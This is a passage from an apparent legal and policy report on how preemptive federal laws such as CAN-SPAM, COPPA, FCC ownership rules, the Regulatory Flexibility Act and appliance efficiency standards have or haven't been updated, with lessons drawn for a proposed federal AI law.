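The CAN-SPAM Act preempts any state law that "expressly regulates" the sending of commercial email, except for rules against "falsity or deception" in those messages. General laws on trespass, contracts and torts also remain in force because they aren't specific to email. GAAIA's bar on laws "specifically regulating" AI model development worked similarly. Clauses like these preempt the laws that legislators write in response to a new technology and leave older, general laws in place.

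The scope of the deception exception has been disputed ever since. James Gordon, a Washington resident, set up internet domains to attract spam and made his living by suing the senders. He sued the marketing company Virtumundo under both CAN-SPAM and Washington's 1998 email law. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that Congress had not intended the federal claim for plaintiffs like him.

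Gordon's state claim was that the emails' "from" lines did not clearly identify Virtumundo. Hogan Lovells' *Ninth Circuit Rules on CAN-SPAM Standing Requirements* explains that the court ruled this was not falsity or deception, so CAN-SPAM preempted the claim. The judges called the exception "limited, narrow" and noted that Washington courts had given "misrepresent" and "obscure" in the state law their dictionary meanings, which could cover innocent mistakes.

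That left states little room to deal with new marketing tactics. Suppose companies find a way to send email that is evasive and annoying but contains nothing false. A state can't ban the practice in commercial email and has to wait for Congress or the FTC to act.

### What the FTC could change, and didn't

The FTC used its CAN-SPAM powers a few times in the early years. In 2004 it required a label on sexually explicit email, and in 2005 it set criteria for deciding whether a message is mainly commercial. In 2008 it barred companies from charging people to opt out or making them visit more than one web page to do so.

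The FTC began reviewing its whole CAN-SPAM rule in 2017. The Act expressly lets the agency change which messages count as part of an existing transaction, shorten the ten-day limit, and name further practices as aggravated violations. It does not let the agency replace opt-out with opt-in. The FTC's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Rule* (2019) announced that the agency would keep the rule unchanged. The FTC approved its publication by 5 votes to 0.

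The ten-day limit for honoring opt-out requests was the best candidate for an update. Six of the twelve comments on it supported a shorter limit, some as short as a day, because software can now process requests automatically. The Online Trust Alliance opposed a change but reported that top retailers already honored requests well within ten days. The FTC kept the limit because nobody had shown how it harmed consumers, and because small firms that process requests by hand might struggle with a shorter one.

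That is a defensible reason, but it puts the whole burden of proof on people who want a change. Someone who gets a few extra emails after unsubscribing is unlikely to commission a study of the harm, while a trade association can ask its members what a shorter deadline would cost.

### Whether the law reduced spam

The evidence on this is thin, because the FTC's 2019 review collected opinions rather than measurements. Nineteen of the 92 commenters said explicitly that the rule was still needed. Eleven strongly criticised it, in terms such as "too weak" and "an abject failure", but didn't ask for its repeal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a consumer group that supported keeping the rule, wrote that there was less spam than a few years earlier. But that fall could just as well have come from better filters and police action against the networks of hijacked computers that sent much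 of the spam.

It is also unclear whether California's law would have done better. *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (Ford 2005) put the volume of spam at more than thirteen billion messages a day. Many senders were criminals or were abroad and out of reach, and they would have ignored an opt-in rule too. The rule would have mattered more for ordinary companies, which CAN-SPAM allows to email people who never asked for it. Since California never got to apply the rule, nobody can measure the difference.

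### Washington's old law comes back

Washington's 1998 email law also bans false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email. For years it was unclear whether the ban covered only subject lines that disguised an advertisement as something else. In *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (2025), customers complained about subject lines that announced the end of a sale that then continued. The Washington Supreme Court decided 5–4 that the ban covers any false or misleading information, as K&L Gates' *Washington Supreme Court Increases Risks of Lawsuits* (2025) reports.

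The damages were $500 per violation, and plaintiffs count each email to each recipient as a separate violation. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation*, counted 105 lawsuits in the first year. They defend retailers in more than a dozen of those cases, and they calculate that one email to 5,000 people could cost a company $2.5 million.

Most of the companies argue that CAN-SPAM preempts the claims. *Brown* did not settle that question, because the federal court had asked only what the Washington law meant. Judge James Robart of the Western District of Washington rejected the argument in *Ma v. Nike, Inc* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act* explains that he found no mention of fraud or tort law in the deception exception and distinguished *Gordon* because it concerned the sender's identity rather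 than the subject line. Other federal judges in Washington had agreed with him by the spring.

The companies' argument still has some support. Morgan Lewis' *Emerging Digital Marketing Risks* (2026) reads *Gordon* and an earlier Fourth Circuit decision as exempting from preemption only state claims that closely resemble traditional fraud. The companies' case looks weakest when a subject line invents a deadline, since that is false in any ordinary sense. It is stronger when the inaccuracy is trivial or nobody relied on it. By April, defendants in at least two cases had asked for an early appeal.

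Washington's legislature took eleven months to correct what it saw as an overreaction, moving faster than any court. The law, which the governor signed in March 2026, cut the damages to $100 and more clearly required that the sender know the subject line is misleading. Congress, by comparison, has left CAN-SPAM's opt-out system unchanged for nearly 23 years.

The episode also supports the case for uniform rules. Plaintiffs have filed similar suits in Maryland, Indiana and Florida under old state laws that few people had used. According to Sheridan and colleagues, when a Washington legislator asked an opponent of the reform to name a subject line that was safe from a lawsuit, the opponent couldn't. A company that emails customers in every state has good reason to want one answer about which subject lines are legal, and CAN-SPAM's exception has failed to provide one for two decades.

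### Children's data: the parts the FTC could revise

COPPA requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. The same rule applies to any other service with "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. Congress left the details to the FTC, whose first rule took effect in 2000.

The statute lists obvious kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, and lets the FTC add any other identifier that makes it possible to contact a specific person. The FTC used this power in 2013 to cover "persistent identifiers", such as the numerical internet address of a child's tablet, which companies use to recognize the same user across websites. That brought much targeted advertising to children under the law. The 2013 revision also added photos, videos, voice recordings and precise location.

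In 2025 the FTC added government-issued identifiers and biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face templates, to the definition of personal information in its children's privacy rule. It also required separate parental consent before a company shares a child's data with others, unless the sharing is integral to the service, and barred companies from keeping the data indefinitely.

The open-ended item in the statute allowed the FTC to make both of these substantial revisions. The cigarette law, by contrast, had a closed list of warnings, and in August 2026 the Fifth Circuit found that the FDA had probably exceeded its powers by adding to it. But the FTC was slow, with the first major revision coming thirteen years after the first rule and the second another twelve years later. The second revision took more than five years from the start of the review to the final rule.

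The FTC could not change the age limit or the knowledge standard, because Congress fixed both in the statute. COPPA therefore does not protect 13-year-olds. It also gives companies that run general-audience services a reason not to find out how old their users are, because they can avoid the law's duties that way. The FRONTIER Act would divide power between Congress and the Under Secretary in much the same way.

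### What COPPA leaves to the states

COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal treatment of the same activity. Children in several states sued Google for tracking them on YouTube without their parents' consent, and Google argued for a broad reading of that clause. The children relied only on state privacy and consumer law, but both sides agreed that the alleged conduct would also violate COPPA. A trial judge held that COPPA preempted the claims.

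In *Jones v. Google, LLC* (2023), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. The court reasoned that a state law is inconsistent if it contradicts federal law or obstructs its aims, and that a state law that requires the same thing as federal law does neither. On Google's reading, COPPA would have preempted every state claim about children's online privacy, which would have made the word "inconsistent" redundant. The FTC told the court that it agreed with the outcome.

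This matters for updating because the lawsuit depended on the FTC's 2013 revision, which added persistent identifiers to its rule. Families could then bring state claims over the conduct the revision covered, even though COPPA itself gives them no right to sue. That made thousands of them potential enforcers of one agency's update. Under a stricter preemption clause, only the FTC and state attorneys general could have enforced it.

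*Jones* involved state duties that matched the federal ones, so it doesn't settle how far a state may go beyond them. States have still tried to go further. Since 2020 California has barred companies from selling the data of anyone under 16 without consent, and it treats a company that willfully disregards a user's age as if it knew that age. California thus made, for its own residents, versions of two changes that the FTC could not make, a higher age threshold and a broader test of what a company knows.

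### The bills that would replace COPPA

Congress has come close to changing both. The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent on March 5, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage* (2026). Edward Markey wrote the original House bill in 1998. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the new bill would extend the protections to teenagers aged 13 to 16, who could give their own consent.

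The House and Senate disagree about the knowledge standard. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026), the Senate bill would also cover companies whose knowledge of a user's age is "fairly implied" by objective circumstances. A House privacy bill would keep actual knowledge for smaller companies and hold larger platforms responsible if they willfully ignored signs that a user was a child or teenager. The test for larger platforms resembles California's wording, which suggests that Congress can still draw on state laws when it leaves states free to legislate.

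The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29. It includes privacy protections for minors along with rules on parental controls and online harms. The bipartisan deal behind it nearly collapsed over preemption. Democrats objected that the committee's version would displace too many state laws, and the sponsors rewrote the clause to allow stricter state laws. Representative Frank Pallone called the result "a floor, not the ceiling" in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

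Neither bill had become law by October. The main obstacle was a separate Senate proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give social media platforms a duty of care toward minors. Members in both chambers treated that duty as a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), and Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the act without a vote. As with stored email in 2016, a dispute over a separate issue held up an update that had broad support.

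### Comparing the three

The table counts an update when a change altered what companies or officials had to do in practice.

| Statute | What states may add | What an agency may change | Years between updates | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECPA | Stricter limits on their own officials | Nothing in the 180-day rule | 24 to *Warshak*, then 5 to California's law | A federal court, then a state legislature |
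| CAN-SPAM | Rules against falsity or deception, and general laws | Details such as the ten-day limit | 4 to the FTC's 2008 changes, then 17 to *Brown* | The FTC, then a state court |
| COPPA | Laws that are not "inconsistent" with it | The definition of personal information, but not the age limit or knowledge standard | 13, then 12 | The FTC |

The only updates in the CAN-SPAM row are the 2008 changes, which were small, and *Brown*, which interpreted a state law older than the federal one. Counting either as an update is generous. In every row, the provision that Congress fixed in the text (the 180 days, the opt-out system and the age of 13) has not changed since it passed.

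Comparing the three statutes doesn't establish that strict preemption kept CAN-SPAM from changing, or that the FTC's broader power kept COPPA more up to date, because the statutes differ in too many other ways. ECPA restrains the government, so a court could use the Fourth Amendment to update it. No constitutional right protects people from marketing email, so a court could not have imposed an opt-in rule even if Congress had left the states alone. Spam filters also removed much of the public's reason to complain about CAN-SPAM, while worry about children online kept growing.

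COPPA combines a fairly strong agency power with fairly weak preemption, so its record can't show which of the two mattered. The FTC, which administers both COPPA and CAN-SPAM, revised its COPPA rule in 2013 and 2025 but left its CAN-SPAM rule unchanged in 2019. The difference may be due as much to the commissioners' interest in children's privacy as to the powers Congress gave them.

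## Compulsory review: media ownership rules and the Regulatory Flexibility Act

An agency can review a rule and leave it unchanged, as the FTC did with its spam rule in 2019. Congress sometimes orders agencies to review their rules on a fixed schedule, and two of these orders are old enough to provide evidence on whether required reviews lead to changes, though neither concerns federal preemption of state law. Section 202(h) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 covers limits on how many broadcast stations one company may own. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 covers regulations that are costly for small businesses.

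### Thirty years of media ownership reviews

In 1996 Congress relaxed many of the limits on broadcast ownership and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to review the rest every two years. The FCC must decide whether each rule is still "necessary in the public interest as the result of competition", and must "repeal or modify" any rule that no longer serves the public interest. In 2004, after several late reviews, Congress changed the interval to four years.

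The FCC has still been late. Most of the dates below come from the National Association of Broadcasters' *Petition for Writ of Mandamus to the Federal Communications Commission* (2023), in which the trade group asked a court to end the delays.

| Review | When the FCC finished | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Mid-2000, after Congress set a 180-day deadline | A report that could not itself change any rule |
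| 2000 | 2001 | Mainly a summary of recent actions |
| 2002 | Mid-2003 | Looser limits, most of which a court blocked |
| 2006 | 2008 | A looser newspaper rule, which a court blocked |
| 2010 | Never separately | Merged into the 2014 review |
| 2014 | August 2016 | Few changes, then looser limits on reconsideration in 2017 |
| 2018 | December 2023 | All rules kept and one tightened |
| 2022 | Apparently still open in early December 2026 | None yet |

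A review schedule in a statute seems to need someone to enforce it. The FCC finished three of these reviews soon after someone outside the agency intervened. Congress set the deadline for the first. In May 2016 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, criticized the FCC for going nearly a decade without completing a review, and the FCC issued its order three months later. The FCC finished the 2018 review just before a date set by another court.

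The newspaper rule shows that finishing reviews on time would not have been enough to keep the rules up to date. Since 1975 the FCC had barred companies from owning both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area. It decided in 2003 that the ban was no longer needed. Prometheus Radio Project, a group that supports community radio, and others challenged the decision, and the Third Circuit sent most of the FCC's changes back in 2004. The same court blocked a narrower change in 2011. The FCC repealed the ban in 2017, but the Third Circuit ruled that the agency had not properly considered the effect on ownership by women and minorities. Radio Online's *FCC Order Reinstates 2016 Quadrennial Media Ownership Rules* reported that the FCC then had to restore the ban and several other old rules.

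The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). It found the FCC's decision reasonable on the evidence available and held that agencies have no general duty to commission studies. The newspaper ban had lasted 18 years after the FCC first decided to drop it. In 2003 the compulsory review had worked as Congress intended, and most of the delay after that came from litigation.

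The results also depended on who ran the FCC. The agency kept most of its limits in 2016, then loosened several the next year under a new chairman, using much of the same evidence. Requiring an agency to review a rule still leaves its leaders to decide whether the rule should change.

### What happens when an agency keeps an old rule

The 2018 review took five years. It "changed almost nothing", according to the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Broadcasters challenged the result, and in July 2025 the court threw out one of the rules the FCC had kept.

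That rule stopped a company from owning two of the four most popular television stations in a market. The FCC said the top four stations were the most likely to produce local news, but the only supporting evidence it cited was a 2003 report based on an even older study. The FCC had also once justified the number four by citing an audience gap between the fourth and fifth stations, but it now admitted that the gap had disappeared. The court found these reasons inadequate and vacated the rule itself, with a 90-day delay.

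The FCC's media ownership review is the best evidence that compulsory review can have some force. Section 202(h) made the agency decide whether to keep the rule, so a court could check whether its reasons were out of date. If the FCC had left the rule alone, broadcasters would have had no new decision to challenge.

But the Eighth Circuit did not require much justification for the radio limits, which have not changed since Congress set them in 1996. The FCC left Spotify, podcasts and satellite radio out of the market it examined, and the court accepted this because broadcast radio is free and needs no internet connection. Broadcasters pointed out that the same eight-station limit applies in Chicago, which has over 130 stations, and in Kansas City, which has 45. The court answered that the FCC did not have to justify each number again every four years. So an agency can keep a rule through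 decades of technological change if it gives current reasons for the rule as a whole.

### A review that can only loosen

Some companies had avoided the FCC's limit on top stations by moving a second network's programs to a low-power station or a secondary channel. In the 2018 review, the FCC also extended the limit to cover this, but the Eighth Circuit struck the extension down. The court held that "modify" in section 202(h) lets the FCC relax its rules but not "wedge in new, burdensome rules on broadcasters", as quoted by the law firm Wiley in *FCC Approves Broadcast Ownership NPRM Advancing 2022 Quadrennial Review*.

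The Third Circuit had rejected such a one-way reading in 2004. The Eighth Circuit's view fits the purpose of the 1996 act, which was to reduce regulation, but it means that the FCC can find a loophole during a review but be unable to use the review to close it. Wiley's *Federal Court Vacates Portions of Local Television Ownership Rule* predicts that the ruling will shape future reviews. It is already shaping the 2022 review, which the FCC opened in December of that year. FCC (2025) asked for comments on possible changes nearly three years later, and ICLE, a research center that favors lighter regulation, responded that the agency should repeal all three remaining rules and has the burden of justifying any it keeps.

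The wording of a review duty therefore matters for a safety rule. Asking whether the rule is still necessary invites an agency to remove it, while asking whether it still gives enough protection allows the agency to strengthen it. Congress can also tilt a review toward protection. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on contaminants every six years, and any revision must maintain or increase health protection. The FRONTIER Act's two-year review of thresholds tilts away from protection, since it covers only increases in them.

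The FCC's biggest change to its ownership rules in 2026 was the repeal of its national cap, which the compulsory review under Section 202(h) does not cover. In July the agency announced a vote on repealing the cap, which kept any one company's television stations from reaching more than 39% of households (FCC, 2026). The commissioners repealed it on August 6 (Parks Associates, *FCC Eliminates National TV Ownership Cap as Broadcasters Seek Greater Scale*, 2026), so an agency that wants to change a rule may not need an order to review it.

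### The ten-year review that agencies mostly skipped

Section 610 applies to almost the whole federal government. An agency must review a rule within ten years of issuing it if the rule has a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities." Small entities include businesses, local governments and nonprofits. The agency considers complaints, overlap with other rules, and changes in technology and the economy, then decides whether to keep, amend or rescind the rule. Like section 202(h), section 610 favors lighter regulation, since its stated aim is to minimize the burden on small entities.

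Compliance has been poor from the start. In 1992 the Small Business Administration asked at least 83 agencies how they were carrying out the reviews. Only 13 of the 55 that replied had published the plan the law required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules*. In late 1998, 8 of the 61 agencies with entries in the government's list of planned regulations said they were reviewing anything under section 610.

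The Congressional Research Service repeated the count for 2004. The June and December lists each had about 400 planned actions that could significantly affect small entities, but few notices of section 610 reviews. June had 35 and December had 31, nearly all of which had already appeared in June. The researchers estimated that agencies were reviewing less than 10% of the rules they should have been. The estimate is rough, because it compares new rules with reviews of rules up to ten years old, and nobody kept a full list of which rules were due for review.

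In 1993 the Commerce Department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Small Business Administration issued 37 final rules that they said would significantly affect small entities. By 2005 they had not announced a section 610 review of any of them. The 14 Commerce rules were all fishing regulations, which the department changes often, so it may have looked at them again without a formal review. More recently, American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* found that the EPA had listed 388 completed actions affecting small entities since 1998. The agency had finished or begun 46 reviews since 1997.

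Agencies had several ways to avoid the duty. The law doesn't define "significant" or "substantial", so an agency could decide that few of its rules qualified. Some argued that the burden came from the underlying statute rather than the rule. Others asked whether amending a rule restarted the ten-year clock. If it did, an agency could postpone the review indefinitely by making a minor edit every nine years.

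The reviews that did happen seldom changed much. Agencies announced 154 reviews between 1997 and 2005. Of these, 97 ended without a new rule, 26 led to rules that added to the burden on small entities, and 15 led to rules that reduced it. The high share that ended without a new rule suggests that most reviews were a formality, though some of the existing rules may have been working well. The 26 that added to the burden show that section 610, unlike the Eighth Circuit's reading of section 202(h), did not stop agencies from tightening a rule.

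### Compulsory and voluntary reviews

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, compared compulsory and voluntary reviews in *Reexamining Regulations* (2007). It studied nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews from 2001 through 2006. Compulsory reviews most often led to no change, while agencies said voluntary reviews led to action more often. Of 64 changes to existing rules that the EPA listed in December 2006, 63 came from its own choice rather than a legal duty to review.

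This comparison makes compulsory review look worse than it probably is. A voluntary review usually begins because a company has filed a petition or staff have noticed a problem, so it is more likely to find something to fix. Agencies also told GAO that they often didn't report voluntary reviews that led to no change, so the count leaves out many of them. And sometimes a compulsory review led to no change because the agency had already updated the rule. One office in the Agriculture Department completed 11 section 610 reviews without changing a rule, but it had amended nine of the rules "numerous times" before the reviews were due.

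The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was an exception. A 1996 law requires it and other bank regulators to look for outdated or overly burdensome rules every ten years. By 2006, its reviews had led to at least four changes in its regulations. It and the other regulators had also sent Congress more than 180 proposals for legislation, some of which became law. Banks had a strong interest in the outcome and the staff to take part, which may explain much of the success. A review aimed at strengthening protection would have fewer participants with that much interest and staff.

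In a 2014 follow-up, also called *Reexamining Regulations*, GAO found that almost all the completed reviews it examined had led to changes or other action. These reviews came from presidential orders that let agencies choose which rules to review. Required reviews may therefore work better when agencies can pick the rules that most need attention, as long as they don't pick only the ones industry complains about.

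Reviews can also be too frequent. The EPA and the FCC told GAO that reviews every year or two left too little time to gather data or see the effects of the last change. The EPA's water office had to review some standards every year, but getting approval to survey companies took more than a year, so it could not do some of the analysis. Federal law requires this approval for requests to ten or more people or companies. An official who needed data from only a few frontier developers might avoid this delay, but a yearly review could still end before anyone knew whether the previous year's update had worked.

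### What a court can do about a missed review

Section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The health groups that sued over cigarette warnings relied on this language.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to do more to keep off-road vehicles from damaging possible wilderness areas in Utah. The Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to take only a specific action that the law requires, and that a general duty to protect the land was too broad to enforce. It added that a judge can make an agency act by a deadline but generally can't dictate what the agency decides. Under this test, a court could probably enforce a duty to complete a review each year, but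 probably not a duty to keep rules "up to date."

Even a specific duty does not guarantee a court order. In a 1984 case known as *TRAC*, the D.C. Circuit listed six factors for judging delay:

- The agency's timing must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable from Congress may show what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than when the matter is economic.
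- The court considers whether speeding up one task would hold up more important ones.
- It also considers who is harmed by the delay and how badly.
- It does not need to find that the agency acted in bad faith.

The third factor should favor ordering an agency to complete an overdue AI safety review, but a small office could use the fourth to defend its delay. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit refused to order the FDA to decide on a generic drug application, even though the agency had missed a 180-day statutory deadline, because the order would only have moved one company ahead of others in the queue. The Tenth Circuit is stricter. It held in 1999 that once an agency misses a firm deadline set by Congress, a court must order it to act.

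Broadcasters asked the D.C. Circuit in April 2023 to make the FCC finish its 2018 review within 90 days. The FCC replied in its *Opposition of Federal Communications Commission to Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2023) that such an order is a "drastic" remedy for extraordinary circumstances. In September the court told the FCC to finish by December 27 or explain why the court should not grant the request. Broadcast Law Blog (2023) noted that even granting the request would only have required the FCC to decide, not to reach a particular result. The FCC met the deadline, but its decision disappointed the broadcasters.

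The court's order may not have changed the FCC's timetable much. One lawyer called it "a Pyrrhic victory" in Communications Litigation Today's *D.C. Circuit's Show Cause Order on FCC Not Seen Changing QR Timetable* (2023), because the FCC had probably planned to finish by then. The commission had been split two to two for more than two years, and a fifth commissioner had taken office only days before the order.

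Courts have hardly been involved in section 610 reviews. In 1996, Congress let small entities sue over missed reviews, but the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 215* reports almost no lawsuits since then. A company that wins such a case gets a review, which may well leave the rule unchanged. Someone who thinks a rule is too weak usually can't sue under the act unless they run one of the small entities it protects.

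### Duties to review, decide and revise

What a court can order depends on what the statute requires the agency to produce.

| Duty | Example | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Review the rule | Section 610 | A review, which may end with no change |
| Decide whether to keep the rule | Section 202(h) | A decision, which the court can overturn if the reasons are poor |
| Revise the rule | The FDA's duty to issue picture warnings for cigarettes | A new rule by a set date, but not its content |

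The FRONTIER Act's yearly review of framework requirements is closest to the first row, and its two-year review of thresholds is closest to the second.

A duty to decide helps people who want weaker rules much more than people who want stronger ones. When the Eighth Circuit found that the FCC had no good reason to keep its rule on top stations, it could give the broadcasters what they wanted by vacating the rule. If a safety group proved that an official had no good reason to keep an outdated AI testing requirement, vacating the requirement would leave even less protection, so the court would have to send the matter back to the same official, who could take years to decide again.

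A duty to revise helps more, but Congress has to say when it applies. Under Section 202(h), the FCC must change a rule only if it concludes that the rule no longer serves the public interest, and an agency that doesn't want to change the rule can avoid reaching that conclusion. A more demanding statute could require a new rule whenever a fact outside the agency's control changes, such as an independent finding that the current test no longer detects a dangerous ability.

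### Rules that expire unless an agency reviews them

Another approach is to make a rule expire if the agency misses its review. In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, HHS issued a regulation under which most of its rules would expire unless it assessed them on time and, if they significantly affected small entities, reviewed them too. HHS generally had ten years after issuing a rule to do this, and five years to catch up on older ones. It presented the regulation as a way to finally carry out section 610.

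Santa Clara County in California and several health groups sued in March. Under President Biden, HHS postponed the regulation and then withdrew it in May 2022. The department had concluded that the reviews would take far more staff time than it had first estimated, and that useful health rules could expire just because nobody had reviewed them in time. Because the regulation never took effect, there is no evidence on whether the threat of expiry would have led to better reviews.

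President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025, when he signed an executive order directing energy and environmental agencies to add expiry dates to many of their regulations. Existing rules would lapse after about a year unless the agency asked for public comment and decided to extend them, for up to five years at a time. An agency normally has to give reasons for repealing a particular rule, so it is doubtful whether it can lawfully repeal hundreds in advance by adding a date.

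Automatic expiry pressures an agency to review its rules only if it wants to keep them. An official who dislikes a rule can let it lapse without having to defend a repeal in court. In a preemptive AI law, expiry could also lead to null preemption, with no rule at either the federal or the state level. If a missed review instead ended the bar on state laws, the federal rule would survive, and developers who wanted national uniformity would have a reason to press the agency to do its reviews on time.

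## Appliance efficiency: deadlines, a fallback standard and state waivers

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act (EPCA) sets national efficiency standards for refrigerators, air conditioners, light bulbs and many other products, and generally bars states from setting their own. It has more mechanisms for updating its standards than the cigarette, spam or children's privacy laws have. The Department of Energy (DOE) must reconsider its standards by set dates, and outsiders can sue if it doesn't. DOE may not weaken a standard. States can apply for waivers. For light bulbs, Congress also wrote a fallback standard and let two states apply it early.

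### The 1987 bargain

Congress passed EPCA in 1975, after the oil embargo, and at first relied on labels and voluntary targets for 13 kinds of home appliance. In 1978 it told DOE to set mandatory standards instead. DOE missed several deadlines and by 1983 had decided that nine priority products needed no standard. Under the law at the time, a finding of "no standard" also displaced state standards (null preemption). A federal appeals court rejected DOE's reasoning in 1985, when there were still no federal standards ten years after the act.

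Several states had been setting their own standards, and some had petitioned DOE for waivers. Manufacturers wanted one national rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had won the 1985 case, negotiated a compromise with the appliance industry, and Congress enacted it in 1987. Manufacturers got uniform standards and a bar on state law that was harder for states to escape. In return, NRDC got specific standards in the statute, dates by which DOE had to consider stricter ones, a stronger right to sue if DOE missed those dates, and a ban on weakening the standards.

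This almost exactly matches Hills's account of preemption, in which state laws push businesses to ask Congress for a federal law. But while the manufacturers still needed its agreement, NRDC demanded ways of updating the federal law. People who want stricter AI rules have the same opportunity until a preemptive bill passes.

### Thirty-four missed deadlines

DOE missed all 34 deadlines that had come due for 20 categories of product, according to GAO's *Energy Efficiency* (2007). It had issued 11 of the required rules late and had not issued the other 23. Some were 15 years overdue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does much of DOE's analysis, estimated that the delays for just four types of product would cost the country at least $28 billion in lost savings by 2030, after subtracting the higher price of more efficient appliances. The standards that DOE finished were expected to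 save consumers nearly $125 billion by the same year, so the program was worth having despite the delays.

GAO could not establish why DOE was so slow, because the department had not recorded how long each stage of its work took. Some of the causes DOE gave were of its own making. In 1996 it adopted a procedure called the Process Rule, which ranked pending standards by how much energy they might save. Low-priority products got no attention, regardless of the deadlines Congress had set. Congress also contributed to the delay. In 1994 DOE tried to catch up by proposing standards for eight products at once. The proposal drew more than 5,000 responses and strong objections from industry, and Congress then imposed a one-year moratorium on new standards.

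Fifteen states and New York City sued DOE in 2005. The preemption clause had taken away their power to regulate, but they could still go to court, and the deadlines gave them something specific to enforce. DOE agreed in a 2006 consent decree to clear the backlog by 2011. GAO doubted the plan, which called for six times the workload with only slightly more resources. DOE still finished most of the overdue rules by the 2011 deadline or within months of it, and it issued roughly 40 new or stricter standards between 2009 and 2016.

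In 2007 Congress added a recurring review to the older list of deadlines. Within six years of issuing a standard, DOE must either propose a stricter one or publish a finding that no change is needed. If it chooses no change, it must review the standard again within three years, half the usual time, which is a good way to discourage reviews that are a mere formality.

DOE fell behind again during the first Trump administration. In October 2020, states and advocacy groups sued over missed deadlines for 25 kinds of products, and in 2022 the Biden administration agreed to new deadlines for 20 of them. Deadlines have worked reasonably well for appliances, but only after years of delay and two rounds of lawsuits. Refrigerators improve slowly enough that a standard can still save energy if it arrives five years late, whereas a test for frontier AI models might be useless by then.

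### The ban on weakening a standard

The 1987 act required most central air conditioners to have an efficiency rating of at least 10. DOE was supposed to decide by January 1994 whether to raise that minimum. On January 22, 2001, two days after President George W. Bush took office, DOE published a rule raising it to 13. The new administration postponed the rule's effective date twice without asking for public comment, then replaced the rule with one that set the minimum at 12. For the same cooling, a unit rated 13 uses about 23% less electricity than one rated 10, while a unit rated 12 uses about 17% less.

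NRDC, other groups and several states challenged the change. DOE argued that it could still weaken a rule that had not yet taken effect. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). It held that the ban on weakening applies as soon as DOE publishes a standard in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Manufacturers had to meet the rating of 13 from 2006.

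Under *Abraham*, a few days' delay in publication can decide whether a standard is almost permanent or can be withdrawn. This matters because many rules come out at the end of a president's term. DOE withdrew a later rule on electric motors that an official had signed but the Federal Register had not yet published. DOE had estimated that the rule would save businesses up to $56 billion over 30 years of sales, and manufacturers and utilities supported it, according to Utility Dive.

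In May 2025 the second Trump administration announced 47 deregulatory actions, most of them aimed at efficiency standards for products such as dishwashers and stoves. Environmental Health News' *Energy Department pushes major rollback of appliance and energy efficiency rules* reported that the plan would cut more than 125,000 words of federal regulations. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge*, one of DOE's arguments is that the ban protects only standards Congress wrote, not those DOE later set by regulation.

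If that is right, DOE could undo nearly every improvement it has made since 1987. The argument looks weak, because the air conditioner standard that the court protected in *Abraham* was itself a DOE regulation. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) adds that the statute lets people petition for an amended standard only if it would be stricter, which suggests that Congress did not expect amendments that weaken a standard.

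DOE has also tried to make new standards harder to issue. In July 2026 it proposed changes to the Process Rule that it said would "permanently end" appliance mandates (Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports that the proposal would bring back a version from President Trump's first term that the Biden administration had reversed. *DOE wants to ‘permanently end’ appliance efficiency requirements* (Walton, 2026) quotes a consumer advocate who called it an "obstacle course of restrictions." The ban on weakening standards does not prevent DOE from stopping new ones, because failing to issue a new standard does not weaken an existing one.

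Walton (2026) reported in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* that manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process but said the changes should not "apply retroactively to standards already finalized". This may be because a company that has already redesigned its washing machines gains little if competitors can go back to selling cheaper, less efficient ones. A ban on weakening standards can therefore gain support over time from companies that have already complied with them.

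The ban limits DOE but not the courts. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sent a dispute over gas appliance standards back to a lower court, after the government's own lawyers had said that the standards rested on a flawed reading of EPCA (Holland & Knight (2026)). A fast procedure for updates is also of little use if a court later makes the agency start over. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for several states that had challenged a 2024 standard for cooking appliances, which DOE had issued through a shortcut called a direct final rule. Congress created the shortcut in 2007 for standards that manufacturers, states and efficiency advocates jointly recommend. The court objected that the public had received no advance notice or chance to comment. It ordered DOE to reconsider the rule (Farah (2026)).

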